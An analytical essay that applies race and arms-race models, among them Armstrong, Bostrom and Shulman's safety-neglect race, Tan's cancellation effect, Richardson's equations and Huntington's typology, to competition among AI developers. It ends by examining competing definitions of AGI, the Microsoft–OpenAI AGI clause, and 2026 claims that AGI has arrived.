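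In 1961, von Braun followed the logic of leapfrogging when he advised Johnson to pursue a goal so distant that the Soviet lead hardly mattered.

The leading American AI developers are nearly level, and most of these models predict the greatest effort when rivals are close. Chinese developers are behind but have not given up. They may expect to leapfrog the leaders, or they may think second place is worthwhile. Graylin's argument that China is mostly competing for adoption would fit the second explanation.

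### Winning by neglecting safety

In a patent race, a firm goes faster by spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility of going faster by taking less care. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

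A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the prize gap in this model, though it may come from dislike or fear as well as money.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, s, and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The loss is δ/n, from the added risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more.

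Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, so that capability and safety cover the same range, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
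| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every column. Halving enmity between two teams that know nothing about their capabilities removes the risk completely. More teams make a disaster more likely in all these cases, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

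Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second. If its lead in capability is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is less cautious when its lead is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, though they acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret could get in the way of building trust.

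Rivals' behaviour also depends on how close the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race of many rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Racers who ignore safety move faster but risk losing everything they have gained, and racers tend to copy whichever behaviour brings larger gains. If ignoring safety makes a racer 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is near, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of disaster exceeds 78%. The group would do better with safe behaviour once the risk exceeds 33%, so between 33% and 78% the racers end up worse off as a group because they race unsafely.

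Below 33%, haste is also better for the group, so Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race in the same way. Safe behaviour spreads more easily when the prize is so far off that the gains from each round matter more than the prize does. In this model, a finish line is therefore most dangerous when the racers believe they are close to it.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a very large disaster might not stop the racers. In the model, first circulated in December 2025, two sides can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a value V, most or all of which goes to the side that deployed it. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each side loses D, including the side that waited.

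Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 500 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30. The side that waits while its rival deploys expects −0.2 × 500, or −100, because it shares the risk of disaster and gets none of the benefit. Both sides would rather deploy first, although doing so has a negative expected value.

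The expected cost of disaster, 100, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". In the example, going first is better than following whenever V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 while the upper one rises to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without discouraging either side from going first. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

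A side that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of avoiding disaster at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D, the loss from a disaster, or 50. In the example, that reduction is enough to make it deploy first even if AGI has no value. Tan sees such reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing partly by the danger of leaving the field to others.

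The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one side holds back, the rival deploys. If holding back could mean that neither side deploys, the example compares −30 with 0, and waiting is better. Tan acknowledges that nuclear deterrence works this way, since a country that does not strike first can normally expect to survive. He also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably hold back if the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs what the first mover stands to gain. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before the race starts, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating.

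Under that answer, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. The size of the disaster matters a great deal if each thinks the other might wait, but it has no effect on who goes first if both are sure that the rival will deploy. Tan's model is therefore better evidence of how a race could continue after rivals lose confidence that the other will wait than of whether they have lost it. His evidence that developers already sacrifice safety for speed is also limited. It includes OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to dissolve the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, after both of its leaders had resigned.

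Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. In one, a regulator could require each side to post a deposit before deployment and keep it if that side's system had no independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to bring about the outcome that is best for both sides together, which Tan concedes is impossible when D stands for global ruin. He argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

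The other proposal is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, the first side to deploy gains nothing over its rival and bears the cost of deployment, so the motive to go first disappears. Smaller shares weaken that motive much less. In the example, giving the loser a quarter only raises the value at which going first becomes attractive from 12.5 to 25. The loser's share must be about 48% to make the sides wait until deployment is worth the risk to both together.

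According to Tan, monitoring would help for only part of the race. A leader that could verify that its rival was years away could concentrate on safety. But a laggard that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard had less to fear from losing. This would depend on the winner sharing the prize even after it had become much stronger than the loser.

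### Attacking a rival that is about to win

Doubts about whether a state will keep its word once it grows stronger can also lead to war. The political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in later work, called this a commitment problem. Wars are costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway if one side is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to respect the settlement later.

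Suppose two states divide something worth 1, and each holds half. One expects its rival's progress to reduce its own share permanently to 0.10. If it attacked now, it would keep its half but lose 0.15 in the fighting, leaving it with 0.35, so it does better to attack than to wait. If it expected its share to fall only to 0.40, it would do better to wait. A state does better to launch a preventive attack when the decline it expects is larger than what it would lose by fighting.

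The rising state would like to avoid this war. If it also loses 0.15 by fighting, it too ends up with 0.35. It could promise to keep 0.60 and leave its rival 0.40, which would be better than war for both. But after its rise it could take 0.90, and nobody could make it honour the promise. Even if the offer is sincere, the declining state has to consider what a later government would do with the power, and has no reason to count on more than 0.10.

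The rising state could make a concession immediately, while its rival can still defend what it has. Powell's work shows that whether concessions can prevent war depends on how fast power shifts. If it shifts slowly, the rising state can keep making concessions that its rival prefers to war. A large, sudden shift may require more compensation than the rising state can give at the time. A race with a finish line and a wide prize gap could produce such a shift, and both states would see it coming.

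If an attack might fail to stop the rival, the state in the example should attack only when the chance of success is above 37.5%. It should also wait if its losses from war would exceed 0.40, and losses in a war between nuclear powers could easily be higher than that.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give two reasons for doubting that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. First, destroying a programme might not be feasible. Some strategists hope to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, but it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Second, both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make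 them careless about safety but also less likely to start a preventive war.

The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI systems are visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, even if neither side had planned to attack the other's laboratories.

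Fearon's 1995 article also explained how states can go to war because they disagree about who would win. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could each believe they had the stronger position.

### When the prize, the players or the line are unclear

Most of these models assume that everyone knows the size of the prize. A firm can reasonably estimate what a patent is worth, but no one knows what the first AGI would be worth, or the second. Tan assumes that the first country to get it would dominate all others, while Arbel and Tokson expect a small gap. The racers' beliefs determine how they behave, even when those beliefs are wrong. In the worked example, two racers who wrongly thought the loser would get nothing, when it would really get 50, would each spend 24 a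 year instead of 9. A state that wrongly expected its share to fall to 0.10 instead of 0.40 would start a war because of that mistake.

The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. A single decision-maker in Moscow would probably have abandoned the Soviet Moon rocket soon after Apollo 11. AI competition is even harder to reduce to two players, since American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones. A government might also want to slow down while its companies speed up, or the reverse. Tan argues that the cost of disaster would still cancel out with more than two players, but leaves a full analysis to future research.

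Finally, the racers in these models know when the race is over. A patent race ends with the discovery, Armstrong and colleagues' race ends with the first AI, and Tan's ends with deployment. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the leader slows down once it knows its rival has dropped out, but a real leader may not find out for years, as the American bomb project showed. If rivals could not agree on what counted as AGI, a laggard would not know when it had lost, and a government considering a preventive attack would not know how long it could safely wait.

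## How rivals behave when nothing ends the contest

The best-known model of an open-ended rivalry has no prize and no winner. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, developed it between the world wars, when many people blamed the First World War on competition in weapons. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Race*, politicians and the public could not explain such a long and terrible war as the result of anyone's calculation, and seized on the idea that an arms race could develop a momentum that made war inevitable.

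### Arms that grow with the other side's arms

Richardson wrote one equation for each country. If x and y are their stocks of arms, then

change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = lx − by + h

The first term is reaction, which leads a country to add arms when its rival has more. The second is restraint, which slows the buildup because a larger stock costs more to keep. The third is a fixed grievance, which makes a country arm even against a rival that has no weapons.

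Suppose each country has a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 10, and both start with no arms. Each at first adds arms at a rate of 10 a year. As the stocks grow, restraint increases twice as fast as reaction, and growth stops when each country's stock, x, reaches 20, where 0.5x − x + 10 = 0. If the reaction is 1.2 instead, it outweighs restraint at every level, and growth speeds up.

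| Years after the start | Arms of each country, reaction 0.5 | Arms of each country, reaction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

Neither country wins in either case. At 20 each, both keep paying for arms that give neither an advantage. If one country's grievance then doubled, that country would settle at 33 and its rival at 27. In the case where arms keep growing, only something outside the equations, such as war or bankruptcy, can stop the growth.

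Each country's arms settle at a fixed level whenever the product of the two reactions is less than the product of the two restraints. A calm country can therefore keep the arms from growing without limit even if its rival is nervous. If the calm country's reaction is 0.5 and the nervous country's is 1.2, with everything else unchanged, their arms settle at 37.5 and 55 respectively.

The outcome can also depend on the starting point. Suppose both reactions are 1.2 but each country feels goodwill, represented by a grievance of −10. Both disarm completely if each starts with fewer than 50 arms, and both arm without limit if each starts with more than 50.

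Richardson applied the equations to European military spending before 1914, and later researchers criticized his statistics. Strategists also objected that such models concentrate on how each side arms in response to the other and neglect the political quarrel between them. Richardson himself thought the equations described only what would happen if people did not stop to think.

### Marathons and dashes

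The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought governments chose their arms more deliberately. His *Arms Races* (1958) listed 13 races since 1840 and described three ways a race could end: the rivals went to war, they agreed to stop, or one got the balance of power it wanted and kept it until the other gave up. A country's goal was nearly always parity or superiority, so whether it had reached that goal depended on what its rival did next.

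Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace them with better kinds. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon “of undetermined distance”, which ends when one or both runners are exhausted, or when the one about to fall behind pulls out a gun. He likened a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. He wrote that arms races are “always beginning, never ending” when innovation is fast.

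He concluded that a quantitative race was more likely to come to a definite end, in war, agreement or victory, and that a qualitative race was safer partly because it was less likely to end.

The naval rivalry between France and Britain shows how a new technology can restart a contest. In the 1850s the French had far fewer sailing ships, so they concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain's larger industry then pulled ahead, with 53 afloat to France's 35 in 1861. By then the French had moved on to ironclads. In May 1861 they had 15 built or under construction to Britain's seven, but by 1866 Britain led again by 19 to 13. France, having lost money and some pride in these rounds, eventually stopped trying, and the two fleets returned to the 3:2 ratio of 1840.

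A leader in a qualitative race has an awkward choice, because a better weapon devalues the ones it already has. In 1905 Britain began building the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Britain had 63 of the older ships and Germany had 26, so Britain had more to lose. By 1908 Britain had authorized 12 of the new ships and Germany nine. Huntington still thought Britain was right to build the *Dreadnought*, because other navies were about to build similar ships. He argued that in an arms race, it tends to become politically necessary to build what is technically possible.

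Qualitative races were also cheaper in his view, because governments mostly moved money from old weapons to new ones. British naval spending, for example, fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. In a quantitative race, governments took more and more resources from civilian use and had to stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice.

Huntington also argued that war was most likely early in a race, before each side had got used to the other's regular increases. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified the 12 completed races by how they ended. Five led to war after about five years on average, three ended through arms control after about 11, and four petered out after about 20. These averages are weak evidence that long races are safer, since a war cuts a race short. The editors also counted the Anglo-German naval race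 as having petered out in 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

### Leading and following without an end

Economists have asked which firm tries harder when each innovation only leads to the next. In 1991 Reiko Aoki published a model of product innovation as an endless race. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, describes an earlier version, in which the follower earns a profit only if its technology is close enough to the leader's. A firm can therefore earn a monopoly profit, the smaller profit of one of two competitors, or nothing. Although the race has no last step, the leader has a reason to widen the gap until the follower's profit disappears, and the follower has a reason to prevent this.

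Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that a firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind, to retake the lead or at least avoid being left behind for good. Firms therefore do not always compete hardest when they are closest, whereas in many models of races with a finish line they do. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. If one dominant firm would earn more than two equal ones together, the leader usually has more to gain from effort than the follower.

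When people play such games in a laboratory, the leader tends to stay ahead. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) ran races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules should have determined whether competition lasted, but players responded much less to those changes, and most races settled into an entrenched lead and less research overall. Investment was highest when rivals were close, which fits Hörner's theory poorly. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, an experiment with a target to reach, players also tried hardest when tied, and followers tried least.

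In another group of models, a laggard must catch up before it can take the lead. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) sets out a simple version with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Research that produces an average of z steps a year costs z²/2. A follower also gains steps for free by copying, at a rate h. If the leader takes another step, the follower automatically learns the previous one, so the leader gains nothing and does no research.

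Suppose the leader earns 1 a year, the follower earns nothing, and two level firms earn s each. A level firm will then choose

z = −(r + h) + √((r + h)² + 2(1 − s))

where r is its discount rate. A high r can stand for impatience or for a belief that the market will soon disappear. Fierce competition means a low s, because level firms undercut each other's prices. With h = 0.1, the model gives these rates of research, in steps a year:

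| Discount rate | Level firms earn | Research by each level firm | Research by a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 each | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | nothing | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 each | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | nothing | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Competition makes firms that are level work harder to get ahead of each other. It discourages followers, because catching up is no longer profitable. But a follower with a long time horizon also considers the chance of taking the lead later, so its effort falls by only about a quarter, compared with almost two thirds for a follower with a short time horizon.

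Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues ran an experiment in which pairs of players chose how much to invest. In some sessions each round had an 80% chance of being the last, and in others a 10% chance. More competition raised investment by players who were level and lowered it for those who were behind, and that drop was significantly larger when the game was likely to end soon. Expecting a long contest therefore gives players who are behind a reason to keep investing, which is good for innovation but also prolongs the rivalry.

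Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues (2001), whose research this simple version draws on, allowed wider gaps between rivals. They found that the wish to escape competition almost always outweighs the discouragement, so competition speeds up growth. A little imitation also speeds up growth, because it brings rivals level more often, but too much slows it.

### The nuclear build-up

The main historical case of open-ended competition began when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The table gives approximate numbers of nuclear warheads, based on declassified American counts and outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

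| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,000 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s and peaked in 1986. None of these events decided the contest.

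Richardson's equations fit the first half of the table better than the second. After 1967 the American total fell while the Soviet total kept rising, which is hard to explain if each side reacts only to the other's numbers. The United States was retiring thousands of older, shorter-range weapons and fitting its long-range missiles with several warheads each. Because of the added warheads, the number that could reach the Soviet Union roughly doubled in the 1970s. In Huntington's terms, the American effort had become more qualitative while the Soviets were still catching up in quantity.

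Both governments also had to guess how many weapons the other had or would soon have. According to Huntington, Congress gave the US Air Force an extra $900 million in 1956 because of reports about Soviet aircraft production that later looked considerably exaggerated. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

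Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon during most of this expansion, admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States had more warheads than it had planned or needed. American planners hadn't known what the Soviets would build, so they had prepared for the worst, and the Soviets had then reacted to the American buildup.

McNamara tried to define how large a nuclear force was enough. He decided that the United States needed to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise the deaths to 39% but the damage to industry only to 77%, because the remaining targets were small and scattered.

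This standard helped hold the number of American long-range missiles steady at 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. It did not give the competition a finish line, because the Soviet Union had not accepted it and went on to build more missiles than the United States. The number of weapons needed to meet McNamara's definition also depended on Soviet forces. If the Soviets learned to destroy more American missiles in their silos or shoot down more warheads in flight, the United States would need more weapons to do the same damage. Huntington had warned in 1958 that goals stated in absolute terms are often actually relative.

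### Why defence can look like preparation for attack

The missile defences that the Soviets began building around Moscow in the 1960s show how this could happen. The defences threatened nobody directly, but American planners worried that they might stop a retaliatory strike and so make a Soviet first strike safer. One American response was to put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm the defences. The Soviets did the same in the 1970s. As the warheads became more accurate, a single missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and both countries had reason to feel less safe.

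The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure the arms are only for defense, and the rival's response leaves the first state less secure. This can happen even if neither wants war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve both purposes. It eases if states can acquire defenses that are plainly useless for attack.

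A finish line can reassure a rival because it shows what an expensive effort is for and where it can stop. NASA, for example, stopped ordering Saturn V rockets once it had enough for the Moon landings. A government in an open-ended contest can truthfully say that it wants only a small safety margin, but its rival wants one too, and they can't both be ahead. Neither can name a level at which it will certainly stop, because that depends on what the other does. A cautious rival therefore plans for each increase to be the start of a bid for dominance, even though it might be the last.

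Poor information makes this worse. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Both governments believed they were behind, even though soldiers are much easier to count than most modern military capabilities.

### When losing a round is survivable

An open-ended contest also gives a losing side less reason to despair. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a state fought because it expected its share to fall from 0.50 to 0.10 permanently, while war would leave it with 0.35. Suppose instead that it expects the same fall to last only five years, after which its share returns to 0.50 for the next 20. Its average share over the 25 years would be 0.42, so it does better to accept the loss and catch up.

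The Cold War offers some support for this. Some Americans called for an attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the US government did not attack then or when its monopoly ended in 1949. In 1960 the Soviets had less than a tenth as many warheads as the Americans, and they responded by building more. But both governments may have held back more because they feared nuclear retaliation than because they hoped to do better later. France accepted second place at sea in the 1860s without any such fear to restrain it, so its case is cleaner evidence.

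Huntington expected qualitative leads to be short. The Soviets needed four years to match the American atomic bomb but only ten months to match the hydrogen bomb, and by 1957 the two countries were level in developing long-range missiles. He thought separate groups of scientists working on the same problem would usually solve it at about the same time. Even when one group solved it first, producing the new weapon in quantity took so long that the rival could start its own programme. He concluded that a qualitative arms race might be a desirable form of competition if the alternative was war.

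A contest without a finish line can still have a point of no return. In Hörner's model, firms that are behind invest heavily because they fear being left behind for good, and in experiments by Breitmoser and colleagues, leads mostly lasted. A state that believes it is close to such a point has the same reason to act desperately as one about to lose a race.

The other objection is that small risks add up over time. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, wrote in the issue that reprinted Huntington's essay that war might be unlikely in any given year, but that the contest was a standing danger. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 33% over 40 years, so an open-ended rivalry can be calmer than a race at every moment and still be more dangerous in total. Huntington would answer that the yearly risk falls as rivals get used to each other. The Cold War did end without a nuclear exchange, though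 we can't tell from one case how much of that was luck.

### How AI development fits these models

AI developers react to one another's spending and releases much as Richardson's countries react to arms. Unlike weapons, which are a burden on the state that keeps them, AI models earn money, so success can loosen the restraint on spending by attracting more investment. Companies would also build AI without any rival because customers pay for it, which corresponds to a large fixed term in Richardson's equations. If the rivalry ended, development would therefore slow but continue.

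Adding a competitor can also make a stable contest unstable. In the stable example, two countries with reactions of 0.5 stop at 20. If a third joins and each reacts to both of the others, each country's combined reaction equals its restraint, and all three arm without limit. But AI developers may respond mainly to whoever is ahead, and then an extra competitor would matter less.

Competition in AI is mostly qualitative, since each new model makes older ones less valuable, including the developer's own. A developer that holds back a better model may only be letting someone else release one first, as Britain might have done by holding back the *Dreadnought*. Huntington's finding about cost does not apply to AI, however. Developers have spent more on each generation because better models have needed more chips and data centres. The data centres remain useful for the next model, so some of a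 developer's lead lasts into the next round. AI systems that do AI research could preserve even more of it.

The leading American developers resemble the level firms in the step-by-step model, which do the most research when they earn little profit from being level. In the simple version of the model, the leader does no research, which is plainly wrong for AI, where a company in front keeps spending. Hörner's and Aoki's models allow for a leader that continues to invest. They also give a reason to watch for the gap at which a follower loses its customers or investors. A follower could fall that far behind long before any company meets an agreed measure of AGI.

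McNamara could look for a point at which the United States had enough nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union had a limited number of cities and factories to destroy. Nobody has found a comparable limit to the commercial or military value of more capable AI. The security dilemma applies strongly to AI, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair its own systems or attack someone else's. Outsiders cannot count capability or see unreleased models, so a false belief in an "AI gap" would be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was.

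A government that falls behind for a year still has its territory, its tax revenue and probably its nuclear weapons, and can fund another attempt. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may not be able to. The same setback could therefore be tolerable for the United States or China but desperate for a firm competing on its behalf.

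## Whether AGI or another declared goal could end the competition

American developers and politicians name AGI as the end point of the AI race more often than anything else. The idea is old enough to count as a goal stated in advance. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security. The definition described AI that rivals the human brain and can do almost any industrial or military job requiring human intelligence. Since then, people have used the term for many different goals.

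### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone would have to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether the system must beat an average worker or the best one. Whether a system qualifies also depends on what people allow it to do. *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of medical research, where whether an AI system can outperform a human researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. A laboratory test of the system alone therefore could not settle the question.

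*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 instead of a single threshold for AGI. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult on most of them. It is "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Narrow systems have their own scale, on which the Go-playing program AlphaGo ranks as "Virtuoso".

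Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging, the lowest level. Its full name is "Emerging AGI", so a developer could have claimed AGI of a sort in 2023. But Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the Competent level comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Google DeepMind was still working on how to measure progress in May 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposed a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

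Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, came closer to a rule that an outsider could check. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, adapted from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The score doesn't include physical skills or economic value.

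| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
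| Total | 27% | 57% |

A system that could not store new memories but had full marks for everything else would score 90%, although a person with the same memory problem could hardly hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scored both models with averages that penalize such gaps. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average was 80, but its geometric mean was 6.3, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together and falls sharply if one is close to zero. A strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would be zero, because it could not store memories. Two laboratories could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about how close a system was to AGI.

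By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had posted no scores for newer models on the project's website. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), one of those colleagues, Adam Khoja, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those figures. His forecast uses a slightly lower finish line than the definition, 95% instead of 100%.

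Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Wording also affects forecasts. In an older survey that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116.

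### When money depended on the definition

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Under a contract clause that has since ended, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

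The charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

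Profits are far easier to check than intelligence. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that nobody considered AGI, or build a highly intelligent system and give it away. The two companies could also have started arguing long before any system earned that much, because the reported test concerned the ability to generate the profits.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Once the panel had done so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not give the panel a definition of AGI to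 apply.

The clause seems to have lasted only six more months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement that replaced the AGI threshold, which nobody could identify, with fixed dates. OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030, “independent of OpenAI's technology progress”, up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

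The clause could not have ended the race even while it was in force. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself and gave it rights to models that OpenAI built after AGI, so both companies evidently expected to keep developing AI beyond that point.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, just over four months after the amendment, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which would have given the panel its first serious case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with “Welcome to the AGI era.” Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a remark about history and that OpenAI had not officially declared AGI. In an interview, Brockman went further and said he personally thought “we're there”.

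Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on 8 September that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang was not a neutral judge. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he gave no definition or test.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that people put into words.

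Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagrees with his colleague. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Hassabis wants evidence of original thought, and in February he proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905. This would be a clear test, but it would not work on Astra and its rivals, because their training data already includes Einstein's work. Someone would have to train a separate model only on texts from before 1901.

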